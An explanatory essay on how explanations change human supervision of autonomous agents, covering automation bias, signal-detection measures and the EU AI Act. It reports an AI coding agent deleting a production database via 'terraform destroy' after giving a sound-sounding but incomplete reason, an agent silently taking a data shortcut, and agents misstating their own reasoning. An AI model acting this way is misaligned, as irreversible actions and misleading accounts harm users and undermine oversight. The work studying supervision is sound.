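# How explanations change human intervention when people supervise autonomous agents

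## What supervising an autonomous agent involves and why explanations are offered

Supervising an autonomous agent means watching or reviewing what a robot, self-driving vehicle or piece of software does on a person's behalf, and stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong. Older research on the subject covers process plants and flight decks, while newer research covers agents built on language models, which write code, search the web and operate other programs. In both settings, designers often give supervisors explanations of the machine's behaviour, hoping that understanding it will help them judge when to step in.

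In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes one such decision. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a state file. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. When the agent began creating a long list of resources he knew he already had, he stopped it and asked why. It answered that Terraform had no record of any existing resources. He cancelled the operation, told the agent to delete the duplicates and went to fetch the missing file.

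Grigorev did not notice that the agent then unpacked his archive and loaded an older state file, which listed the entire infrastructure of an online course platform. Soon afterwards the agent said it would switch to the command "terraform destroy", because Terraform had created the resources and removing them the same way would be "cleaner and simpler". He found this logical and let the command run. It deleted the platform's database, including two and a half years of students' work, and the automated backups. Amazon's staff found a surviving copy and restored it 24 hours later.

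The agent's reason was sound as a general rule, but it left out the one fact that mattered, the state file the command would read. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, while Grigorev blames his own reliance on the agent. We have only his account, written afterwards, and we can't know whether he would have stopped the same command if the agent had given no reason.

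Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, define a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own to reach a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. A program that only completes lines of code does not qualify. Robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs that learn by trial and error also fit this description. The supervisor is the person who watches or reviews the agent's work and can stop, correct or replace it. An intervention is any act by which the supervisor does this, including rejecting a proposed action. An explanation is information about what an agent is doing, why, or how it tends to behave, given to help the supervisor understand it.

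Grigorev made both kinds of intervention error. He missed an error when he let the destroy command pass. Earlier in the project, he had intervened needlessly by overruling the agent's good advice to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. He wanted to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. He was right to stop the creation of duplicates, but slightly late, because some already existed.

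### Four forms of oversight work

Professionals seem to stop agents in mid-action rather rarely, although that is what most people picture when they think of supervision. Dhanorkar and her co-authors interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, all of whom used software agents at work, 12 of them daily. They sorted what the developers did into four forms of oversight, each of which can involve an explanation.

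| Form of oversight | What the supervisor does | What an explanation can supply |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Sets permissions, prohibitions and standing instructions before assigning a task | How the agent tends to behave, where it fails, what its default settings allow |
| Co-planning | Drafts a plan with the agent and splits the task into small parts | The agent's reasons for preferring one approach to another |
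| Real-time monitoring | Watches the agent work, and pauses or stops it | The current step and the stated reason for it |
| Post hoc review | Checks and corrects the finished work | What the agent changed, and why |

The developers argued with their agents most during co-planning. They asked why a design needed two classes, or why the agent had laid out the folders in a certain way, and they changed the plan before any code existed. They hardly monitored the agents in real time. Most participants never looked for the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the few who did only glanced at it. One of them estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons a tenth of the time, and said it sounded confident regardless.

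Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers did little watching because they mostly handed over small tasks that finished within a minute or so. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer, and all were experienced users. The finding may well not carry over to agents that run for hours.

The developers discussed post hoc review more than any other form of supervision, and in these reviews explanations had already begun to replace the actions they explained. Several participants treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it then did. One read each stated reason, looked at the work that followed, and was satisfied if the two matched. This checks whether the agent was consistent, and Grigorev's agent would have passed because it did exactly what it had announced.

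Usage figures from Anthropic also suggest that people push back more on plans than on single steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a particular action. The gap is hard to interpret, because most of the single actions were probably harmless and a user may reject a plan out of taste. People who review fewer individual actions also do not necessarily supervise less. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each action but interrupt it more often when something seems unusual.

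### What a supervisor needs before stepping in

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, argues that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. Grigorev had control, since he could have halted the command at any moment, but he lacked the observation he needed to know that he should. In the systems that Passi and Singh studied, builders favoured intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

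Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows that a supervisor who sees only the result can miss a faulty method. Researchers there asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to compute averages for each fly and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group mean, so the final figures fell within the permitted range, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

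Going through the steps takes a lot of time and effort, however. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Nobody will read that much for every question. Explanations are attractive because they shorten such a record to something a person can take in, but they may leave out the detail that would have revealed an error.

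Some explanations describe an agent's general behaviour. A policy summary, for example, shows selected examples of how the agent acts in different situations. Other explanations account for a single decision, as in "I will use Terraform because Terraform created these resources". Grigorev might have learned from an explanation of general behaviour that the agent would load whatever state file it found in an archive and act on it without asking. Such an explanation helps a supervisor decide what to delegate and which moments to watch, but the supervisor cannot tell from it when one of those moments has arrived.

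Explanations also differ in timing. An explanation given before the agent acts leaves time for discussion, though the agent may later depart from the plan. One given during the work can still prevent harm if the supervisor reads it fast enough. One given afterwards can only guide repairs and future delegation. Grigorev's repairs included taking away the agent's permission to execute Terraform commands, reviewing every plan himself and running every destructive command by hand.

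Language-model agents usually write their own explanations. Passi and Singh warn that these explanations are often inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect, and that even a coherent one may not improve the supervisor's understanding.

### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that same operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Operators are poorly prepared for both tasks. Their skills fade without practice, so they are out of training when they have to take over, which is probably when unusual skill is needed. They also lose track of the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone called in by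 an alarm has to act on very little information.

Monitoring a machine is also difficult. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a machine is used because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An operator could follow the decisions in detail only if the machine used methods and worked at a speed that the operator could follow, even where these were not the most efficient.

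Approval prompts have much the same weakness as the written log. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the result in support of replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. Still, the decline over a session is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

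Automation bias means using an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It produces two kinds of error, which Skitka defines and measures in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information.

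In Skitka's experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick and responded to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate.

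Students who had the aid still gave more correct responses in total than those without it (88.67 against 83.68), so it did not do harm overall. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can apparently rely on a machine even when they underestimate how reliable it is.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe it as a shift of attention from the automated task to the person's other work, and report that it is more likely when the system is highly reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, ties it to manual tasks competing for the operator's attention. Some shift of attention is sensible, since a supervisor who checks everything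 might as well do the job alone, so it is hard to say how little checking is too little.

Overreliance occurs when a person accepts an AI system's output or action that is wrong. It can happen without complacency, for example when a supervisor checks carefully but lacks the knowledge to see the mistake.

### What the law assumes, and two opposing expectations

European law already relies on people to supervise high-risk AI systems, which include certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment. The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables supervisors, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits and to interpret its output correctly, using available interpretation tools. Supervisors must also be able to override the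 system, halt it safely with a stop button or something similar, and remain aware of automation bias.

These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce.

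Article 14 lists interpretation among the remedies and automation bias among the dangers, but does not address whether interpretation might increase automation bias. Expectations differ on this. Explanations may expose errors, because the supervisor can compare the stated reason with what he or she knows, notice a mismatch, and step in where an unexplained action would have passed. In support of this, Merritt and colleagues cite earlier research in which complacency toward reliable systems was more likely when the aid's behaviour was not explained. Alternatively, explanations may reassure the supervisor, who then accepts a fluent reason instead of checking and intervenes less whether the agent is right or wrong. The number of interventions may fall in either case, so counting them cannot show which effect occurred.

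There is an example of each in Grigorev's evening. When he asked why the agent was creating so many resources, it answered that Terraform had found nothing in place. This contradicted something he knew for certain and led him straight to the missing file. The agent's later reason, that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created, would have sounded equally sensible whichever state file the agent had loaded.

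## How to tell better intervention from less intervention

### When stepping in is worth its cost

A supervisor is rarely certain that an agent is about to go wrong, so the decision to step in depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose that letting a wrong action pass costs M, that stopping a correct one costs F, and that the supervisor thinks this particular action is wrong with probability p. Letting it go ahead has an expected cost of p × M. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, since the supervisor loses something only if the action was correct. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

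p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless intervention, the supervisor should intervene when the chance of error is above 1/11, or about 9%. That means stopping even an action that is 90% likely to be correct. The stakes were more lopsided for Grigorev, because checking the destroy command would have taken a few minutes and running it nearly lost the course platform's database. If missing the error was a thousand times as bad as checking needlessly, he should have let the command run only if he was more than 99.9% sure it was correct. He found the agent's reason logical, but that didn't justify so much confidence.

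The formula assumes that stopping a wrong action causes no loss. If the interruption causes a loss of F whether or not the action was wrong, the threshold becomes F/M, or 10% instead of 9% in the same case. The simplification therefore matters little when errors cause large losses.

The probability p applies to a single action and depends on everything the supervisor knows about it, including any explanation. A useful explanation raises p for wrong actions and lowers it for correct ones. An explanation that lowers p for every action reduces the number of interventions without helping the supervisor choose them better.

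### Sensitivity and criterion

Experimenters cannot observe p directly, but they can record which actions people stop. They can then use signal detection theory to derive two separate measures from those records. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying the theory to people who oversee AI. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well people detect errors, from response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

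The theory assumes that every action arouses some degree of suspicion in the supervisor. Wrong actions arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the theory usually represents them as two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the level of suspicion at which the supervisor steps in, measured from the midpoint between the curves. Both follow from the share of wrong actions that the supervisor stops (H) and the share of correct actions that he or she stops needlessly (N):

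d′ = z(H) − z(N)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(N)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A d′ of zero means the supervisor cannot tell wrong actions from correct ones. A positive c means reluctance to intervene, and a negative c means readiness. If someone stops every wrong action, z(H) is infinite, so researchers usually adjust the count slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, added half a case to each count and one to each total, which would turn 20 errors caught out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21.

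The labels vary between studies. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats accepting the AI's advice as the positive response, so its "false alarm" is accepting wrong advice, which for a supervisor would be a missed error. Reversing the labels leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c. Some experiments on vehicle management report the rates of correct acceptances and correct rejections, which are enough to calculate d′ and c.

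For example, a supervisor might review 100 actions, 20 of which are wrong. A missed error causes 10 units of harm and a needless intervention causes 1. Explanation A only reassures the supervisor, while explanation B helps the supervisor tell wrong actions from correct ones.

| | No explanation | Explanation A (reassures) | Explanation B (informs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions stopped, of 20 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
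| Correct actions stopped, of 80 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Intervention rate | 28% | 16% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 80% | 88% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.03 | 2.12 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Total cost | 96 | 128 | 48 |

Both explanations lower the intervention rate, but only the informative one lowers the cost. The reassuring one raises it by a third, because the supervisor misses 12 errors instead of 8. Almost all of that increase comes from a shift in the supervisor's criterion, as d′ hardly changes.

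A company that tracked only more familiar measures would conclude that the reassuring explanation had worked, and would miss the damage. The share of correct decisions rises from 76% to 80% with the explanation, because this measure gives missed errors and needless interventions equal weight. The share of interventions that address a real error also rises, from 43% to 50%.

The example also shows how far a supervisor's criterion can be from the best one. Evidence about an action multiplies the odds that it is wrong, and the threshold derived above requires those odds to exceed F/M. If q is the overall share of wrong actions, the cheapest criterion is

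c* = ln[((1 − q) / q) × (F / M)] / d′.

For the supervisor without an explanation, this gives a best criterion of about −0.84. The actual criterion is 0.29, so the supervisor is much too reluctant to intervene. The supervisor's own judgement results in a cost of 96, whereas stopping all 100 actions would cost 80. Moving to the best criterion would lower the cost to about 66 with no gain in understanding. The informative explanation lowers it to 48, even with a criterion that is still too high, and combining the explanation with the best criterion would lower it to about 35. A warning to be more careful might therefore help this supervisor, but not as much as the informative explanation.

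An explanation can also make a supervisor too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found this effect, although the supervisors in its experiment were five language models, not people. The models judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke one, and they could always see the evidence of a broken requirement. The experiment varied how much checking was reported in the accompanying trace. When customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the models caught at least 99% of the errors whichever trace they saw. But they wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no trace and 60% with a detailed one.

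Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% as the models became more suspicious (c fell from −0.94 to −1.59), without a measured loss of sensitivity (d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66). The evidence for greater suspicion is firmer than the evidence that sensitivity stayed the same, because the models missed so few errors that the estimates of d′ depend heavily on the correction for extreme shares. Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed trace is worth using only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a needless rejection. The experiment had no human supervisors, and nobody has shown that people would react to the same traces in this way.

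All of these calculations require someone to know which actions were wrong. Langer and colleagues note that this is easy for inaccurate outputs but harder for unfair ones, where the researcher must first choose a standard of fairness. Similarly, when a user rejects a software agent's plan because they prefer to organise the code differently, it is unclear whether to count a needless intervention or a caught error. It is also unclear what counts as one opportunity to intervene. A reviewer who reads a log of 90 messages and objects once could be counted as making one decision or 90, and the value of N depends heavily on which count is used.

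H is also hard to interpret on its own. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer of the planted dangerous commands as a session went on. This fall in H could mean that they had become less suspicious in general, or had stopped reading closely enough to notice the danger. The share of harmless requests they refused over the same period would help to distinguish the two.

### Why trust ratings cannot replace behaviour

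Asking people how far they trust a system is much easier than planting errors and recording what they do. Researchers also often treat trust and reliance as interchangeable, which Patton (2023) criticises in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. Trust is an attitude toward a system, whereas an intervention is an act on a particular output. Trust could rise with either explanation in the worked example, since both give the supervisor a reason to let more actions pass.

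*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that measured both trust and behaviour. It analysed the results of 126 people who steered a ship on a simplified radar screen. One of six other ships was reacting to their movements, either closing in on them ("hunting") or copying their moves to keep its distance ("shadowing"). Participants moved, watched how the other ships responded, and ended the trial when they felt ready to name the hostile ship and its behaviour. The task was hard, partly because every ship made a random move about a quarter of the time. In earlier experiments, unaided people had identified the ship and its behaviour correctly only about half the time.

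In 16 of the 26 trials, an automated aid highlighted the most suspicious ship from the sixth move onward. It was right 87% of the time. Half the participants also read a sentence giving the reason, for example that Ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of their previous 15 moves. Rejecting the highlighted ship was equivalent to intervening.

The aid raised accuracy to 75%, but people using it still did worse than the aid would have done alone. The explanation raised trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but made no detectable difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the aid. When the aid was wrong, people followed it 74% of the time with the explanation and 68% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

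This evidence is limited because the aid was wrong on roughly one trial in eight, so each person saw only about two wrong highlights. The published statistics are compatible with anything from an 8-point fall in compliance with wrong advice to a 20-point rise, so the experiment cannot rule out that the explanation increased overreliance. There is also no sign that the explanation improved sensitivity. Calculated roughly from the published averages, d′ was about 0.7 without the explanation and 0.6 with it.

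The participants seem to have read the sentence. When it first appeared, they took 2.3 seconds before their next move, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. The sentence included a count of matching moves, and a low count could have warned them that the aid had little evidence. People apparently did not use the count that way, or not often enough to affect their decisions.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, where dependence means acting on a system's recommendations or choosing to use it. The correlation across people was quite low on average. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, found an average correlation of 0.15, with individual results ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. At 0.15, differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in dependence. The 2024 review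 also found that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

Some experiments find a closer link between trust and compliance. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked students to avoid ship collisions using an imperfect aid, and found correlations of 0.45 to 0.67 between the two. Even the highest of these leaves more than half of the variation in compliance unexplained. We also can't infer from a correlation across people what will happen when an explanation changes their trust. In the second of the two experiments, half of the 56 students saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. They rated their trust slightly lower than the others did (7.24 against 8.10 out of 10), yet followed wrong advice slightly more often (61% against 51%). Predicting overreliance from the trust ratings would therefore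 have given the wrong direction, though both differences could be due to chance.

Trust may have more to do with whether a supervisor looks at all. Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, measured by eye movements, so people who trusted the automation more tended to watch it less. That average rests on three correlations from two studies, with 35 and six participants. If the correlation holds up, a trust questionnaire could hint at how much attention people pay, but an experimenter would still have to observe which errors they caught.

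### Adding time to the measurement

H, N and the measures derived from them leave out when an intervention happened. Stopping "terraform destroy" before it runs and stopping it halfway through both count as catching the error, although only the first saves the whole database. In the threshold, M grows as harm accumulates, and for an irreversible action it may reach its full value at once.

Waiting also gives the supervisor more evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as accumulating cues until the supervisor has enough evidence to justify intervening. According to the paper, the delay between a cue and the failure it predicts limits how soon anyone can act. An explanation could shorten the wait by pointing to the decisive cue early, or lengthen it by giving the supervisor more to read.

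The hostile-ship experiment shows why speed and accuracy need to be measured together. People who made more moves before deciding were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.47. The aid improved accuracy and also reduced the number of moves people needed from about 20 to about 16. People averaged 16.5 moves with the explanation and 15.1 without it, but this difference could again be chance. If Patton and colleagues had recorded only the number of moves, they could not have told a quick decision based on better evidence from a hasty one.

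Average reaction time also leaves out missed errors, because they have no reaction time. For example, a supervisor who catches eight obvious errors in two seconds each and four subtle ones in ten seconds each averages 4.7 seconds. If a reassuring explanation then leads the supervisor to miss the subtle errors, the average falls to two seconds, and the explanation appears to have made the supervisor more than twice as fast. A safer measure is the share of all errors that the supervisor stops before they do harm, reported alongside the share of correct actions stopped.

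### When errors are rare

Experimenters include many errors because they need them to measure intervention. If an agent errs once in 100 actions, a participant has to review about 2,000 actions to see 20 errors. Making a fifth of the actions wrong is far more practical, but people behave differently when errors are that common.

The best evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect among trained radiologists and airport screeners, and among drivers watching for hazards. Real targets are often even rarer than in these experiments.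 *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts their frequency in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%.

*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two likely reasons. People demand stronger evidence before they declare something a target (a higher criterion), and they stop searching too early when they have found nothing. Stopping early is worse in a way, because the searcher may never see the evidence, and changing the criterion can't make up for that. A supervisor who skims an agent's log after 200 uneventful entries is probably in much the same position, although reading logs differs from searching images and the size of the effect may differ.

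A higher criterion is partly a sensible response to rare errors. If only 1% of the actions were wrong in the worked example, the best criterion for the supervisor who had no explanation would rise from −0.84 to about 2.1, with the same costs and sensitivity. At that criterion, the supervisor would catch only about 6% of the errors. But if a missed error cost 100 times as much as a needless intervention, the best criterion would be close to zero even at this error rate, and the supervisor would catch about 71% of the errors.

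People do not seem to make this adjustment fully. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, an unequal distribution of rewards helped people find rare targets, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had more influence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was interspersing short runs of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that it worked at least partly by lowering the criterion.

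Whether an explanation helps or harms can depend on how often the agent makes errors. Suppose the supervisors in the worked example stop the same shares of wrong and correct actions as before, but now review 1,000 actions of which ten are wrong. Without an explanation, they miss four errors and stop 198 correct actions, at a cost of 238. With the reassuring explanation, they miss six errors but stop only 99 correct actions, at a cost of 159. This explanation did harm when a fifth of the actions were wrong, but now it saves money unless a missed error costs more than about 50 times as much as a needless intervention. With the informative explanation, the cost is 119, and this remains the best of the three options however much a missed error costs.

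## Showing supervisors how a reinforcement-learning agent behaves

The informative explanation in the worked example was hypothetical. Reinforcement-learning researchers have tried to build real ones, usually by showing people how an agent behaves before they supervise it. The researchers hope that supervisors will then know which moments to watch.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. It learns a policy, which gives the probability of taking each available action in each state, or situation the agent is in. Many agents also learn action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. On an empty road, a self-driving car can expect about the same reward whether it drifts slightly to the left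 or holds its line, so the two action values are close. If the car in front brakes hard, slowing down has a far higher value than any other action.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people only situations like the second one, which they call critical states. They define these in two ways. The first uses the policy alone and counts a state as critical if

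entropy of π(· | s) < t,

where π(· | s) stands for the policy's probabilities in state s, and t is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. With four actions at 25% each it is 2 bits, and with one action at 97% and the others at 1% it is only 0.24 bits. Low entropy therefore means that the policy nearly always picks the same action.

The second definition uses action values, and counts a state as critical if

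(highest Q(s, a)) − (average Q(s, a) over all actions) > t.

The left-hand side is what the agent would expect to lose by choosing one action at random instead of choosing the best.

Both definitions miss some states that a supervisor would want to see. Suppose a state has ten actions, nine worth 10 points and one worth −90. A policy that chooses evenly among the nine safe actions has an entropy of 3.17 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, so the first definition would miss this state. The gap between the best and the average value is only 10. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in the same year, would rank the state much higher. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), HIGHLIGHTS measures a state's importance by the largest difference between its action values, which here is 100.

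HIGHLIGHTS creates a policy summary from short videos of the important states. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used a version in which each clip runs from ten states before the chosen state to ten states after it. In the original HIGHLIGHTS experiment, people compared the skill of three Pacman agents that had trained for different lengths of time, and they judged it better from these clips than from other kinds of summary. This is useful for choosing an agent, but a supervisor also has to know when a generally good agent will fail.

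Huang and colleagues have the supervisor first look at the agent's critical states, where the choice of action matters a great deal, and check that it acts correctly in them. Later, while the agent is working, she leaves it alone in situations she doesn't consider critical and in critical ones she has already seen it handle well. If a situation seems critical to her but was missing from what she saw, she should take over at once, because the agent has probably not learned that it matters.

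The last step is hard because the supervisor has to notice what is missing. The computer derives the critical states from the agent's policy or values, so an agent that has learned nothing about red lights will produce no clips of them. A short summary also leaves out many situations that the agent handles well, and she has no easy way to tell the two kinds of omission apart. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method demands a lot of mental effort from the user, who must know the task and guess correctly which other states the agent treats as critical.

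### What people did after seeing critical states

Their first experiment used Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. The experimenters showed 72 people six still positions and asked in which ones the next move was critical. People agreed on two, both with the ball about to reach the paddle. Each participant then saw one of five hand-made sets of critical states, or read only that the policy won 95% of the time. One set was correct, and the other four each had one flaw: a missing critical state, a state wrongly marked as critical (in a milder and a stronger version), or a wrong move. Finally, participants said whether they would take control in each of the same six positions.

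Almost half of the people who had seen the agent play correctly in similar positions still chose to take control in a critical position, although they didn't need to. The group that had read only the win rate tended to take control even more often, but the comparison is imprecise because each group had about 12 people.

Seeing the agent make a wrong move increased takeovers. The increase was significant in one of the two critical positions, but also in a position where the move mattered only slightly, so the example seems to have made people more suspicious in general (a lower criterion), whether or not it also improved their sensitivity. A missing critical state should prompt a supervisor to take over at once, but it had much less effect. People who saw a set with a missing or superfluous state took control slightly more often than those who saw the correct set (p = 0.11), and their trust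 ratings were not significantly lower.

The second experiment used real policies for a simulated car that could steer but not brake. Policy A had trained for 10,000 rounds and policy B for 3,000. Sixty people learned about both policies from ten critical states for each, a minute of ordinary driving, or randomly chosen states. They then looked at several traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control.

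People who had seen critical states were less inclined than the other two groups to take control of either policy. They were also more inclined to take control of B, the worse policy, than of A (p = 0.001), a difference that neither of the other groups showed. An informative explanation should have both effects.

But the statistical tests pooled the seven situations, which a good supervisor would have treated differently from one another. Policy B failed in some simple situations that A could handle, including two of the seven. If people became less willing to take over in those two as well, the critical states caused more missed errors with B, even though people rightly judged it the worse driver. The policies' overall crash rates were also close, at about once in 700 time steps for A and once in 640 for B, so a supervisor who distrusted B everywhere would mostly have interrupted correct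 driving.

### Choosing clips for someone who may take over

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) models a person taking over from an agent. The agent follows a fixed policy while the person watches. At each step, the person may stop the agent and take control for h steps, which incurs a penalty c (unrelated to the criterion). The person's policy is also fixed and may be imperfect.

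The model implies a simple rule for stepping in. Let V(s) be the reward to expect if the agent carries on from state s, and W(s) the reward if the person takes over for h steps and then hands control back. Leaving aside any later takeovers, stepping in pays if

W(s) − V(s) > c.

If the supervisor is unsure whether the agent is about to go wrong, the rule becomes the F/M threshold from the earlier discussion of costs, with c replacing F and the harm that a takeover prevents replacing M. The duration h can also change whether a takeover is worthwhile. A driver who prevents one bad lane change, but must then steer for another minute and steers less well than the agent would have, may do more harm than he prevented.

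Menkes and colleagues note that someone who knew all these quantities could calculate the best moments to take over. Real supervisors do not know the agent's policy and have no time to study an explanation of each state while the car is moving. The paper proposes showing them a few recorded episodes beforehand. It offers three ways to score a candidate set of episodes, each measuring how well a computer could learn about the agent from that set alone.

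| Score | What the computer does | Sign of a good summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncertainty | Trains several networks to estimate action values from the summary, and compares how much they disagree with the disagreement among networks trained on all the recordings | Low relative disagreement |
| 2. Value error | Compares the average estimates of the same two groups of networks | Small squared difference |
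| 3. Policy likelihood | Trains a classifier on the summary to predict the agent's actions, then tests it on other recordings | High probability for the actions the agent really took |

The third score is the average of log P(a | s), where P(a | s) is the classifier's probability for the action the agent took. A probability of 80% contributes −0.22, and a probability of 20% contributes −1.61.

There are too many possible summaries to score them all. With 1,000 recorded episodes, for example, there are about eight trillion ways to pick five. Menkes and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm, which starts by scoring random sets of episodes. In each generation, it keeps some of the best sets, makes new ones by mixing episodes from two good sets, and adds some entirely new random sets. The scores improve over the generations.

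None of the three scores contains c, h or the person's own policy, although these determine when a takeover is worthwhile. The researchers warn against summaries that merely reproduce the agent's overall behaviour. Such a summary might show a car changing lanes for no reason on an empty road, which is irrelevant to the decision to take over. But the third score, the only one they tested on people in the takeover task, rewards summaries for reproducing the agent's behaviour in general.

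A pilot study had shown that people learn from clips differently than a classifier does. Participants watched a summary of one agent's behavior and tried to pick out that agent among others. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to choose scenes with collisions, regardless of the agent's speed or lane-changing habits.

For the main test, the researchers built a highway-driving agent that drove well in three of four lanes but followed a crude policy in the leftmost lane, where it concentrated on a single action, either speeding up or slowing down. Each of the 160 participants watched a five-episode summary with either a high or a low score. They then answered ten questions. In each, they watched two scenes that paused after a while and chose the one in which they would take over. Five questions had a correct answer, which was the scene that paused just as the agent was about to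 drive badly. People who had watched the high-scoring summary did better on these five (p = 0.02) and more often recognised the left lane as the place to intervene.

The experiment compared a better summary with a worse one but had no group without a summary, so we can't tell whether the good episodes helped people or the poor ones misled them.

Requiring everyone to stop the agent in one of two scenes has the advantage that the result reflects sensitivity (d′) and not the criterion, which is how reluctant people are to intervene. However, the experiment therefore cannot show how often these people would intervene on a real drive, or how many of those interventions would be needless. The pause also showed people which moment to judge. On a real drive, someone who knows about the left lane still has to notice that the car has entered it and act before the mistake.

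### Letting people search for faults

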